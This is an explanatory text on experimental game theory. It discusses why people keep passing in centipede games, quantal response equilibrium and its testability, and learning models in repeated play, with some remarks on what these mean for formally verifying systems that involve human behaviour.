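In 1995 Robert Aumann proved that players with common knowledge of rationality reach the backward-induction outcome. Common knowledge of rationality means that both players are rational, both know this, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The proof follows the calculation above, where a rational player 2 takes at move 6. A rational player 1 who knows that player 2 is rational takes at move 5, and taking at each earlier move requires another layer of knowledge. Taking at move 1 by this reasoning requires sixth-order rationality, and fewer than a quarter of Kneeland's subjects reached even the fourth order.

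If player 1 passes, common knowledge of rationality has failed, but we can't tell where. Player 1 may not have worked out the game, may doubt that player 2 has, or may suspect that player 2 has doubts about player 1. In the last two cases, passing need not be a mistake.

Philip Reny pointed out in 1992 that once player 1 has passed, player 2 knows the theorem's premise is false, so the theorem no longer predicts what player 1 will do at move 3. If player 2 thinks player 1 is likely to pass again, player 2 should pass too. A player 1 who foresees this has a good reason to pass at the start.

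### One altruist in twenty

How much doubt does it take? A player who passes ends up with half as much as by taking if the opponent takes next, and with four times as much if the opponent passes too and the player then takes. (At move 5 the player also gets four times as much if player 2 passes, because the game then ends.) If q is the probability that the opponent passes, a player who cares only about money should pass when

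4q + ½(1 − q) > 1,

which means when q is above 1/7, or about 14%. This threshold applies at each of the first five moves. At move 6 player 2 has no one left to predict.

McKelvey and Palfrey explained their data by supposing that about 5% of people always pass and that everyone knows this. These altruists needn't be very generous. If player 2 passes at move 6, she gives up $6.40 and player 1 gains $22.40, so anyone who values a dollar for a stranger at more than about 29 cents for themselves would pass.

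A 5% chance of meeting an altruist is below the 14% threshold, but selfish players can profit by imitating altruists, which raises the chance that an opponent will pass. With the payoffs above, the equilibrium is as follows.

- At move 6, altruists pass and selfish players take.
- At move 5, a selfish player 1 is willing to pass only if player 2 is an altruist with probability at least 1/7.
- At move 4, 35% of second players pass: the 5% who are altruists and some of the selfish ones. A player 2 who has passed here is therefore an altruist with probability 5/35, which is exactly 1/7. If more selfish players passed, a selfish player 1 would always take at move 5 and their imitation would not pay. If fewer did, player 1 would always pass at move 5, and every selfish player 2 would want to imitate.
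- At move 3, player 1 expects a pass with probability 35%, well above the threshold, and so passes for certain. Everyone also passes at moves 1 and 2.

One altruist in twenty is enough to make entirely selfish players pass three times in a row. The predicted chance of taking then jumps to 65% at move 4 and 86% at move 5. The observed rise was more gradual, and McKelvey and Palfrey added errors in both actions and beliefs to the model to fit it.

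### Two experiments with chess players

If people pass because they can't reason backwards, or because they doubt that others can, expert chess players facing one another should take at once. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that 69% of highly ranked chess players did so, including every grandmaster. In a laboratory experiment, students matched with chess players also played closer to the equilibrium than students matched with other students. The two groups of students were presumably equally good at reasoning, so this is good evidence that beliefs about the opponent matter.

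In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) tried to replicate the result at two open tournaments in the United States. They recruited 206 players and multiplied McKelvey and Palfrey's six-move payoffs by ten, so that a first mover who took at once would get $4 and the largest possible payoff was $256. Only 3.9% of first movers took at once, and none of the 16 grandmasters among them did. Nearly 45% of games reached the fifth move. First movers who passed earned $44.85 on average, instead of a certain $4.

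The same players also played *Race to 100*, which tests looking ahead with much less interference from motives and beliefs. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 90 can always win, because the opponent must then move it to between 91 and 99, within reach of 100. By the same argument, 80, 70 and so on down to 10 are also winning totals. The second player can therefore force a win from the start, whatever the first player thinks or wants. In 57.3% of pairs, one player reached 10 and then played perfectly.

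Fifteen players made no mistakes in this race game or in a variant with numbers from 1 to 10. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed. Players who solved neither race until the very end passed about as often. Levitt and colleagues conclude that the centipede game is a poor test of backward induction, which seems right for their sample.

The two groups of chess players may have behaved so differently for several reasons. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players knew that they faced another chess player, while Levitt and colleagues' American players probably assumed it but were told only that someone was in another room. The American players also met the same partner in all three games, but they didn't know this in advance, and those who played the centipede game first behaved much like the rest. Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating,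 for instance by agreeing on a draw or on a 60–40 split of the prize money before a game. One grandmaster told them that he would continue because the other man was his friend and he could trust him.

None of these differences clearly accounts for a gap between 69% and 4%, but the 1/7 threshold makes a large gap less surprising. If players in one group think their opponent has a 10% chance of passing and players in another think the chance is 20%, selfish players in the first group should take and those in the second should pass, even if they all reason equally well. Neither field experiment measured what the players expected.

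### How far people look ahead

The chess results don't rule out limited look-ahead among people in general. Even the chess players' success depended on the version of the game. When they could add any number from 1 to 10, the winning totals changed to 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and the share of pairs that solved the game at the first opportunity fell from 57.3% to 12.6%.

But two findings suggest that difficulty looking ahead is not the main reason players keep passing. Rosemarie Nagel and Fang-Fang Tang had players and their opponents choose simultaneously, before the game began, when they would take. These players passed much as McKelvey and Palfrey's had, although they didn't have to work through a sequence of moves. Iriberri and colleagues also tested whether some players consider only the next two or three moves, and found that beliefs about the opponent explained the same choices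 better.

How experimenters present the game also matters, but not in a consistent direction. In *Representation Effects in the Centipede Game*, subjects went further into the game when the payoffs were harder to read, as we would expect if they were struggling to look ahead. But when James Cox and Duncan James presented a centipede game as an auction in 2012, and players had to work out the later payoffs themselves, an unusually large share took at once. Perhaps an auction makes people think of rivals who will buy first.

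Cox and James followed this with *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015). They repeated the original game and then changed it in steps, first giving nothing to the player who doesn't take, then timing the decisions, and finally adding a price clock. The first step changes the incentives as well as the appearance. If the taker's payoffs stay the same, the probability that the opponent will pass next must be at least 1/4, rather than 1/7, for a selfish player to gain by passing. The clock comes closer to changing only the presentation, and an equilibrium analysis would ignore it.

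### When passing doesn't enlarge the pile

An altruist who wants the largest total payoff has no reason to pass if the pile stays the same size. So in 1996 Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the altruist explanation with a *constant-sum* centipede, in which passing only makes the split more unequal. Iriberri and colleagues report that many more people took the pile immediately than in the growing game, though at first still fewer than half did. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey found no sign of people who always pass, and rejected the altruist model in favour of quantal response equilibrium. In that model, people make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more, and they allow for the mistakes of others.

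*Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games* (Wang, 2015) compared a growing and a constant-sum game while asking players what they expected. The games had three moves, and 120 students in Pittsburgh played one or the other for 15 rounds. In the growing game, player 1 could take 20 points on the first move. If player 1 passed, they got 10 points if player 2 then took, and 40 if player 2 passed and player 1 took. A selfish player 1 should therefore pass if the chance of player 2 passing is above 1/3. Wang chose the constant-sum payoffs to keep this threshold the same, so a purely selfish player with the same beliefs would behave identically in both games.

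In Wang's experiment, players best-responded to their own stated beliefs less often in the game with a growing pile, which suggests that some of them wanted a larger total and not just a larger share for themselves. First movers also expected more passing in that game, so a growing pile seems to encourage passing through both what people want and what they expect others to do. Wang also found support for Reny's point. In both games, second movers who had just seen a pass were rarely certain both that player 1 was rational and that player 1 believed player 2 to be rational.

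### Sixteen games for the same people

One centipede game can't distinguish between the explanations, since altruists, optimists and selfish players with doubts may all pass. Iriberri and colleagues therefore designed 16 six-move games in which the explanations predict different choices. They had 151 people in Bilbao play all of them without feedback, choosing in advance when they would take. The table shows how often people chose to take at their first opportunity in five of the games.

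| Game | Player 1 takes at move 1 | Player 2 takes at move 2 |
|---|---|---|
| McKelvey and Palfrey's doubling pile | 4% | 19% |
| Constant sum, as in the 1996 experiment | 22% | 64% |
| Shrinking pile | 64% | 71% |
| Growing pile, little reason for player 1 to pass | 66% | 20% |
| Growing pile, little reason for player 2 to pass | 16% | 57% |

In one of the last two games, 66% of first movers took at once, and in the other 16% did, depending on what they themselves stood to gain. The pile grows in both games, so someone who wanted the largest total would pass in both.

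Iriberri and colleagues then estimated how many people each explanation accounts for, assuming each person followed one rule across all 16 games. About 60% fitted the level-k model and just under 30% fitted quantal response equilibrium. Around 10% played the equilibrium, and 3% aimed for the largest possible payoff. In the doubling game, a level-1 player 1 expects player 2 to choose among the four possible plans at random. This player expects $0.40 from taking at once and $7.45 from always passing, so even a selfish player with this crude belief will pass.

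A more flexible version of the model assigned 14% of people to social motives, but these people cared so little about others that their predicted choices were nearly the same as the equilibrium player's. When Iriberri and colleagues added the altruist explanation to the mixture, it fitted only about one person in ten, and those people would have had to believe that 68% of others were altruists, not 5%.

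I trust the direction of this result more than the percentages. In one version of the estimates, people labelled level-1 chose at random in about 60% of their decisions. A random choice among four plans matches the level-1 rule a quarter of the time, so these people did what the rule predicts in only about 55% of cases. Paul Healy, who elicited both beliefs and preferences in 2017, found more support for social motives. Iriberri and colleagues object that Healy used only games with growing piles, which exaggerate altruism. The objection is fair for testing theories, but a verifier whose system offers people real gains from cooperation should take Healy's result seriously.

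### Noise on top of mistaken beliefs

Noise can keep a centipede game going even if most people would rather take. Once mistakes raise the chance that the opponent will pass at the next move above 1/7, a careful player does better by passing too. Noise may explain the passing by itself, or only together with mistaken beliefs.

*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by changing how people entered their choices. At Caltech and the University of California, Irvine, 192 people played six centipede games in three ways. They chose move by move, chose in advance for every move they might face, or picked one of four plans: take at the first, second or third opportunity, or never. Standard equilibrium theory predicts the same outcome in all three versions. But a level-0 player who chooses at random takes at the first opportunity half the time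 when choosing move by move, and only a quarter of the time when picking a plan. Higher-level players who expect such opponents should therefore also wait longer in the plan version.

Players passed slightly more when they submitted plans than when they moved live. The average game ended at move 4.00 with plans and 3.86 with live moves, counting a game in which nobody took as 7. A model that combined noisy choice with a cognitive hierarchy fitted the data better than either part alone, and leaving out the noise worsened the fit far more than replacing the hierarchy with correct beliefs. Hu and colleagues assumed that both causes affect every player, while Iriberri and colleagues assigned them to different people. Both studies found that neither cause was sufficient on its own. Iriberri and colleagues used plans, so their method probably overstated passing slightly.

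### What the last mover wants

Player 2's choice at move 6 is the clearest evidence about motives because it is the last move, so Player 2 has no need to predict what anyone will do next. Of the chess players who got that far in Levitt and colleagues' experiment, 37% passed, giving up $64 each. Two players with perfect records in Race to 100 reached this move, and both passed. Beliefs about the other player cannot explain this, and carelessness is an unlikely explanation when the choice is between two amounts that differ by $64.

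Such generosity was much rarer in Bilbao, where only about 7% of the second movers who planned to pass at least twice in the doubling game also planned to pass at the end. The stakes and the people were different, but the chess players had also just watched their partner pass three times and may have wanted to return the favour. The people in Bilbao made their plans before their opponent had done anything.

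The *ultimatum game* gives stronger evidence that money is not the only motive. One player, the proposer, offers a way to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who wants only money should therefore accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knows this should offer almost nothing. In experiments since 1982, proposers have typically offered 40% to 50% of the sum, and responders have often rejected offers below about 20%. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 understands the game and would rather give up $2 than accept the split. A model that gives this responder a payoff of 2 for accepting and 0 for rejecting has the wrong payoffs.

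Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour in the Centipede*, tested how much the prospect of a fair split affects passing. They recruited more than 320 people online in 2025 for a six-move game in which the pile grew by equal steps. If nobody took, players in one group got nothing, while players in the other split the pile equally. Backward induction predicts that the first player takes at the first move in both groups. Games were about 24 percentage points more likely to run their full length with the equal split at the end.

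People who had given more to strangers in a separate task also tended to reach later moves, whereas scores on a cognitive reflection test made no significant difference. This fits a social motive better than a failure to think. Selfishness could still account for part of the effect, because player 1 can gain from passing at move 5 if player 2 might choose the equal split, but not if the alternative is zero. Saponara and colleagues' model fit the equal-split group with a weight of 0.4 on the other player's payoff, compared with 0.1 for the other group. Both groups came from the same online pool, so the weight probably reflects the situation, and perhaps people's expectations, as well as their character.

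### Verifying a game that people don't end

Suppose a verifier models the chess players' game and checks the property "the pile eventually reaches $20", or F(pile ≥ 20). The property fails because in equilibrium player 1 takes when the pile is $5, but it held in roughly 86% of games in Levitt and colleagues' experiment. If the property describes something desirable, such as two parties continuing a profitable exchange, the verifier will reject a system that usually works.

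The opposite error, proving a property that usually fails in practice, is worse for safety. The property G(pile ≤ 5), meaning that the pile never exceeds $5, holds in every equilibrium, so it passes even the demanding A-Nash test, but it was false in 96% of these players' games. If the pile represented a growing risk, we would have proved a safety limit that people almost always exceed.

Training people to reason better would not necessarily bring them back to the equilibrium. In the doubling game, player 1's most profitable plan against the second movers in Bilbao is to pass twice and take at move 5. With McKelvey and Palfrey's payoffs, this earns $3.75 on average, compared with $0.40 from taking immediately, the equilibrium action. A selfish player who understood the game and these opponents would therefore pass. However, Palacios-Huerta and Volij's chess players mostly had good reason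 to take immediately against one another, so a verifier who assumed that people always pass would have been wrong about them.

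## Noisy choice and quantal response equilibrium

Mistakes help to explain why people keep passing in the centipede game, but a verifier needs to know which mistakes people make and how often. Under *quantal response*, every action has some probability, but better actions have more, so people make a mistake less often the more they would lose by it. The simplest assumption, that everyone chooses at random some fixed share of the time, is hard to believe because it implies that people throw away $100 as often as a cent. Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, describe quantal response as the most common model of bounded rationality in humans.

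### Costly mistakes are rarer

The idea comes from psychology. When experimenters ask which of two lights is brighter, people seldom get it wrong if the difference is large, but they do little better than a coin toss if it is tiny. In a game, expected payoffs take the place of brightness. The usual version is the *logit* formula, in which the probability of choosing action i, with expected payoff π(i), is

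P(i) = e^(λπ(i)) / [e^(λπ(1)) + … + e^(λπ(n))].

With two actions, choice probabilities depend only on the difference d between the actions' expected payoffs, and people choose the better action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−λd)). The *precision parameter* λ determines how strongly choices depend on payoffs. When λ is zero, people choose at random, and as λ grows without limit, their choices approach exact best response.

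Suppose driver 2 at the three-car crossing knows that both other drivers will yield. Going then has a payoff of 5 and yielding has a payoff of −10, a difference of 15. The table shows how often driver 2 makes the better choice, and how often they would if the difference were only 2.

| λ | Better choice, difference of 15 | Better choice, difference of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 68% | 52% |
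| 0.2 | 95% | 60% |
| 1 | Over 99.999% | 88% |

*Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations* (Liu and Maccheroni, 2023) distinguishes two interpretations of the same formula. In the first, people make errors. In the second, each person chooses perfectly but has private reasons that the model leaves out, such as being late for work, so their choices look random from outside. For a verifier, the first is a failure of best response, while the second is a failure to specify people's real motives. The verifier may not be able to distinguish them from choice frequencies alone.

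### Equilibrium among people who make mistakes

A player who knows that others make mistakes should take those mistakes into account. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built this into an equilibrium concept called *quantal response equilibrium*, or QRE. In a QRE, the players' choice probabilities determine the expected payoff of each action, and the logit formula turns those payoffs back into the same probabilities. A QRE is therefore a fixed point of this calculation. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that every finite game has one, and that logit QRE approaches Nash equilibrium as the noise disappears.

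QRE drops the assumption that people best-respond exactly, but keeps the assumption that their beliefs are correct on average. Each player knows how often an opponent chooses each action, mistakes included, but not what the opponent will do on a particular occasion.

### Matching pennies with a bigger prize

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had students at the University of Virginia play pairs of games, each game once. The students did roughly what equilibrium theory predicts in one game of each pair, but not in the other, a version with changed payoffs.

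One pair of games starts from *matching pennies*. The row player chooses Top or Bottom while the column player chooses Left or Right. Row earns 80 cents for Top-Left or Bottom-Right and 40 otherwise. Column earns 40 when row earns 80, and 80 when row earns 40. In equilibrium each player chooses between the two options with equal probability, and the students' choices split as evenly as an odd number of players allowed. Goeree and Holt then raised row's payoff for Top-Left to 320 cents. Each cell shows row's payoff first.

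| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

Nash equilibrium predicts that the bigger prize won't change how often row chooses Top, though most people would expect row to choose it more often. A player is willing to randomise only if both actions have the same expected payoff, so row's probabilities have to leave column indifferent, and column's payoffs haven't changed. If row plays Top with probability t, column expects 80t + 40(1 − t) from Right and 40t + 80(1 − t) from Left, which are equal only when t is 1/2. The bigger prize changes column's behaviour. To keep row indifferent, column must play Right with probability r such that 320(1 − r) + 40r = 40(1 − r) + 80r, which gives r = 7/8.

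In the experiment, 84% of column players chose Right, close to the predicted 87.5%, but 96% of row players chose Top.

In a logit QRE, Top is worth 280 − 320r more to row than Bottom, and Right is worth 80t − 40 more to column than Left. The equilibrium therefore has to satisfy two equations at once:

t = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(280 − 320r)))

r = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(80t − 40)))

With λ = 0.05 and payoffs in cents, if row plays Top 82% of the time, Right is worth about 25 cents more to column than Left, so column chooses Right 78% of the time. Top is then worth about 30 cents more to row than Bottom, so row chooses Top 82% of the time, as assumed. These two rates are therefore a solution for this λ, and other values of λ give other solutions.

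| | Top | Right |
|---|---|---|
| QRE, λ = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| QRE, λ = 0.01 | 74% | 55% |
| QRE, λ = 0.03 | 85% | 70% |
| QRE, λ = 0.05 | 82% | 78% |
| QRE, λ = 0.1 | 71% | 85% |
| Nash equilibrium (infinite λ) | 50% | 87.5% |
| Students' choices | 96% | 84% |

Logit QRE predicts the right direction, since the probability of Top is above 50% at every positive, finite λ. But that probability never exceeds about 85%, so no value of λ reproduces what the students did. QRE also underpredicted the shift from 50% when Goeree and Holt cut the 320 cents to 44. Nash equilibrium still has row playing Top half the time, and logit QRE never predicts less than about 35%, but only 8% of the students chose Top.

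### Mistakes that build on each other

In matching pennies, the more often the row player chooses Top, the more the column player avoids Left, which limits how often the row player chooses Top. In other games, one player's mistakes make the next player's more likely, so a little noise can move everyone's play far from equilibrium.

Goeree and Holt's clearest example is the *traveler's dilemma*. Two players each claim an amount between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, and then the player with the higher claim pays an amount R to the other. Claiming one cent less than the other player is always better than matching them, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180, whether R is large or small. Nearly 80% of the students claimed 180 when R was 180, but about as many claimed 300 when R was 5.

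If the other player claims 290 cents and R is 5, the best claim is 289, which earns 294. Claiming 300 earns 285, only 9 cents less, while the equilibrium claim of 180 earns just 185. Once there is some chance that others will claim a high amount, claiming too much loses far less than claiming too little, which pushes claims up further. When R is 180, claiming 300 against 290 earns 110 instead of the 469 from claiming 289, so claims do not start to rise. A verifier therefore cannot allow for human error just by adding a margin around the equilibrium.

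### Cheap mistakes at the end of a game

*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) extends QRE to games in which players move in turn. The extended version, *agent QRE*, is backward induction with noise. The last mover chooses by quantal response between known payoffs. The player before calculates the expected payoff of each action from the last mover's choice probabilities, then also chooses by quantal response, and so on back to the first move.

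Suppose that the first player can take a safe 80 cents or leave the decision to a second player. If the second player then does what is best for herself, the first player gets 90 cents, and otherwise 20. In subgame-perfect equilibrium, the first player takes the risk, however little the second player would lose by choosing badly. With noise, the first player's best choice depends on the size of that loss. If λ is 0.05 and a bad choice costs the second player 60 cents, she makes it about 5% of the time, and the risk is worth 87 cents on average. If it costs her 2 cents, she makes it 48% of the time, and the risk is worth only 57 cents, so the first player should take the safe 80.

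Goeree and Holt ran games of this kind. When a bad choice would have cost the second player a substantial amount, most first players took the risk, and no second player made the bad choice. When it cost 2 cents, only about a third of pairs reached the subgame-perfect outcome. Goeree and Holt then multiplied the payoffs by five but kept the cost of the bad choice at 2 cents, so first players had more to lose from the same mistake. Only 16% of pairs reached the subgame-perfect outcome, and 80% ended with the safe choice. Some first players may have feared spite instead of carelessness, because a second player could hurt them at a cost of only 2 cents.

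The same calculation works for the centipede game. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, fitted a noisy model to McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move version. They replaced e^(λπ) in the logit formula with π^λ, so that choices depend on the ratio of the payoffs rather than their difference. Their best-fitting λ of 1.16 gives the following values, in cents.

| Move | Value of taking | Value of passing | Predicted to take | Took |
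|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 320 | 160 | 69% | 75% |
| 3 | 160 | 253 | 37% | 64% |
| 2 | 80 | 185 | 27% | 38% |
| 1 | 40 | 164 | 16% | 7% |

Passing is a mistake only at move 4, but a 31% chance of that mistake makes passing more profitable than taking at each of the first three moves, even with no altruists. The model reproduces the rise in taking from move to move, though the observed rise was much steeper.

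### Where λ comes from

Researchers usually estimate λ by *maximum likelihood*. They solve for the equilibrium at each possible λ, calculate how probable the observed choices would be in it, and choose the λ that gives the highest probability. In the 320-cent game, 24 of 25 row players chose Top and 21 of 25 column players chose Right. Those choices are most probable at a λ of about 0.043, where the predicted shares are 83% for Top and 76% for Right.

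The estimate of 0.043 is for payoffs measured in cents. Because the formula multiplies λ by a payoff, the same estimate becomes 4.3 when payoffs are in dollars. The payoffs at the crossing have no currency. When the others are sure to yield, driver 2 goes 66% of the time if λ is 0.043 and almost certainly goes if λ is 4.3. A verifier who copies λ from an experiment without matching the units has no reason to trust either result.

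Converting the units is necessary but not enough, because λ may also change with the stakes. If λ stays fixed, doubling all the payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ, so people should make almost no mistakes when the stakes are high. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) cites an experiment by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which choices did not become less variable as the stakes rose from several dollars to several hundred. With payoffs in cents, a λ of 0.043 would also practically never produce a mistake as large as that of the chess players who gave up $64 at the last move of the centipede game. Either their λ was far lower or, more likely, they wanted something other than money.

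A λ estimated in one setting can predict behavior in another if the two are close enough. Goeree and colleagues describe an experiment in which two sellers choose prices between 60 and 160. The cheaper seller sells one unit, and the other has to match that price and sells less. Undercutting is always profitable, so the equilibrium price is 60 whether the higher-priced seller sells 0.2 or 0.8 of a unit. Using a λ estimated earlier from a traveler's dilemma, they report predicted average prices of 78 and 128 for these two cases, against observed averages of about 69 and 121. The two experiments drew on the same pool of subjects and matched them in the same way, which someone verifying a road junction can't expect.

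### Could any data contradict it?

QRE fits many experiments well, but *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) showed that QRE in its most general form can fit any pattern of play, so a good fit by that form explains nothing. The general form adds a random disturbance to the payoff of each action, and the player chooses the action with the highest total. The logit formula follows from one particular distribution of disturbances, but the definition of QRE requires only that they average zero.

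Suppose one action pays 1 and another pays 2. Only the worse action's payoff is disturbed, by +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The disturbance averages zero, yet the player chooses the worse action 90% of the time. Haile and colleagues proved that such constructions can reproduce any pattern of play in any one-shot game, as long as every action has positive probability. This holds even if the disturbances must be independent or must all have the same distribution, but requiring both limits what QRE can fit.

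Most applications do impose both, usually through the logit formula, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Haile and colleagues also made the more practical complaint that researchers often estimated a new λ for each version of a game and then judged the model by how closely it fit. In one three-action game from McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 paper, logit QRE gives one of a player's actions almost no probability and can divide the rest between the other two in nearly any way that favours the right one. Fitting λ then means matching little more than one number, so a close fit is little evidence for the model.

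Goeree and colleagues replied by defining a *regular* QRE through four conditions on how people respond to payoffs:

- every action has some probability;
- probabilities change smoothly as payoffs change;
- raising the expected payoff of an action makes people choose it more often;
- people choose an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff.

These conditions rule out many patterns of play without assuming a particular formula. In the 320-cent game, they require row to choose Top more than half the time and column to choose Right between 50% and 87.5% of the time. Less than a fifth of all possible combinations of choice probabilities meet both requirements. Goeree and colleagues also proved that in a game of this type, raising row's prize for one outcome must make row choose the action that can lead to it more often, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts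 no change.

The students' choices pass this test in both the 320-cent and the 44-cent game, although logit QRE with a single λ could not match the choices in either game. The looser version fits because it lets row and column players differ in precision, which is hard to justify here because Goeree and Holt assigned the roles at random.

QRE is harder to fit by adjusting λ when it must predict how behaviour changes from one game to another. In a *volunteer's dilemma*, everybody in a group benefits if at least one person pays a cost to act, such as by reporting a danger. With a benefit of 80 cents and a cost of 20, the chance that nobody acts in the symmetric Nash equilibrium is 12.5% in a group of three and 22% in a group of twelve. In a QRE with fixed λ, noise stops each person's chance of acting from falling below a certain floor, so in large groups the chance that nobody acts drops below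 the Nash level and shrinks towards zero. Goeree and colleagues report that in the laboratory this chance fell steadily as groups grew from three to twelve.

*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) used several versions of matching pennies to test a consequence of QRE that does not depend on the logit formula. The test rejected QRE for the subjects as a group, but could not reject quantal response for more than half of them individually. A single noisy "average human" can therefore be a poor model of a group even when many of its members' choices are consistent with quantal response.

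### Slips and misjudgements

QRE attributes departures from equilibrium to errors in choosing actions, and assumes that people's beliefs about how others will play are correct. The basic level-k model instead assumes that people respond optimally to wrong beliefs. Goeree and colleagues heard from one experimentalist who liked the quantal response part of QRE but not the equilibrium part, which requires beliefs to be correct.

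In the 320-cent game, Top was worth only 11 cents more than Bottom, given what the column players actually did. If row players were as precise as column players seem to have been, with a λ of about 0.045, only 62% of them should have chosen Top. But for a level-1 player, who expects Left and Right to be equally likely, Top is worth 120 cents more, and the same λ predicts that over 99% would choose it. The actual figure was 96%, which suggests that many row players overestimated how often column players would choose Left. Level-1 beliefs fit the 44-cent game less well, predicting 69% for Bottom against an actual 92%, though correct beliefs would predict only 55%.

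People understandably misjudge opponents in a game they play only once. Goeree and Holt proposed *noisy introspection* for such games. A player thinks about what the opponent will do, what the opponent expects, and so on, with more noise at each further step. The player's beliefs about the opponent can be wrong. QRE is more plausible when people play repeatedly. In the more competitive version of the pricing experiment, level-1 to level-3 sellers would charge 88 to 90, and the average price in the first round was 88. Prices then fell well below that as sellers saw what others charged, and QRE came closer to the average over all the rounds.

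The two kinds of error can occur together. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, let players differ in precision and underestimate the precision of others, and found that the cognitive hierarchy model is a special case of their model. Noise may not be needed to explain Goeree and Holt's results. Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, assume that people take another step of reasoning only when the stakes justify the effort. They set one free parameter to match one of Goeree and Holt's games and then closely predicted the results of others.

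System designers should be able to reduce slips by raising the penalty for a mistake, because under quantal response people make a mistake less often when they lose more by it. A higher penalty may do nothing for a driver who is acting sensibly on a wrong belief about what the other cars will do, and who needs better information instead.

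## What people learn when a game is repeated

The usual defence of equilibrium is that people reach it with practice, an argument John Nash made in his 1950 thesis. He suggested that players needn't understand a game if they play it often enough to find out how well each action does. This defence works for the beauty contest, where the average guess moves close to 0 when the same group plays several times, as Camerer, Ho and Chong note in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004). In other games, whether people reach equilibrium depends on what they learn from each round.

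### Learning from rewards and from beliefs

The simplest learning models assume that people repeat what has paid off. In the *reinforcement* model that Alvin Roth and Ido Erev introduced to experimental economics in 1995, each action j has a propensity M, which changes after every round:

M_j(t) = q × M_j(t − 1) + the payoff just earned, if the player chose j

M_j(t) = q × M_j(t − 1), if the player chose something else

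A reinforcement learner chooses each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the total propensity. The parameter q, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly old payoffs lose influence. The learner doesn't need to know the other player's payoffs, or even that there is another player.

*Belief learning* assumes that people try to predict their opponents. In its oldest form, *fictitious play*, a player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as the probabilities for the next round, and best-responds to them. Weighted versions give recent rounds more influence.

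Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combined the two. In their model, known as EWA, each action has an attraction A, and N measures the player's accumulated experience:

N(t) = ρ × N(t − 1) + 1

A_j(t) = [φ × N(t − 1) × A_j(t − 1) + w_j × π_j(t)] / N(t)

Here π_j(t) is what action j earned, or would have earned, against the opponent's actual choice. The weight w_j is 1 for the action the player chose and δ for the others. The parameters φ and ρ determine how fast old attractions and experience fade, and a rule such as the logit formula turns attractions into choice probabilities. If δ and ρ are both zero, only earned payoffs count and the model reduces to a form of reinforcement. If δ is 1 and φ equals ρ, the attractions are the expected payoffs that a belief learner would calculate.

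Two rounds of the 320-cent matching pennies game show the difference. Suppose the row player chooses Bottom both times, while the column player chooses Left and then Right. The row player earns 40 cents and then 80, but would have earned 320 and then 40 by choosing Top.

- For a reinforcement learner who starts with a propensity of 100 for each action and forgets nothing, Bottom rises to 140 and then 220, while Top stays at 100.
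- A fictitious player who starts with one imaginary observation of Left and one of Right puts the chance of Left at 2/3 after the first round. Top is then worth 227 cents and Bottom 53. After the second round the chance of Left is 1/2, and the values are 180 and 60.
- Take an EWA learner with δ = 0.5, φ = 1, ρ = 0, N(0) = 1 and attractions that start at zero. After the first round, Top has an attraction of 0.5 × 320 = 160 and Bottom has 40. After the second, Top has 160 + 0.5 × 40 = 180 and Bottom has 40 + 80 = 120.

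| Model | Chance of Top after round 1 | Chance of Top after round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | 42% | 31% |
| Fictitious play | 100% | 100% |
| EWA (logit, λ = 0.01) | 77% | 65% |

The same experience pushes the reinforcement learner towards Bottom and the other two towards Top. When Camerer and Ho fitted EWA to three sets of experimental data, they usually estimated δ at around 0.5, so people seem to learn from payoffs they missed, but about half as much as from payoffs they received. Statistical tests generally rejected both pure reinforcement and pure belief learning, although belief models did better in some constant-sum games.

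### A hundred centipede games

Fictitious play predicts that, with practice, players in a centipede game will stop passing at the last move, then at the move before it, and so on back to the start.

In *Experimental Results on the Centipede Game in Normal Form*, Nagel and Tang (1998) ran five sessions at the University of Bonn. In each session, 12 people played a 12-move game 100 times against randomly changing opponents. Both players chose in advance when they would take. The first player chose the equilibrium action, taking at move 1, in only 0.5% of rounds. Players mostly planned to take between moves 7 and 10. Four of the five sessions showed no trend toward taking earlier over the 100 rounds, and the fifth showed a slight one.

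The players were still responding to experience. Among first players who had planned to take at move 9, those whose opponent took before them planned an earlier move for the next round in 38% of cases and a later one in 13%. Those who took first planned an earlier move in 9% of cases and a later one in 29%. These adjustments go in opposite directions, so they can continue for a long time without bringing anyone closer to equilibrium. They also became rarer, and after about 50 rounds most people repeated their last choice.

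Part of the difficulty is that players get less feedback than in the beauty contest, where everyone hears the winning number. A player who takes first never finds out how long the opponent would have waited, and can only guess whether taking one move later would have doubled the payoff or lost most of it.

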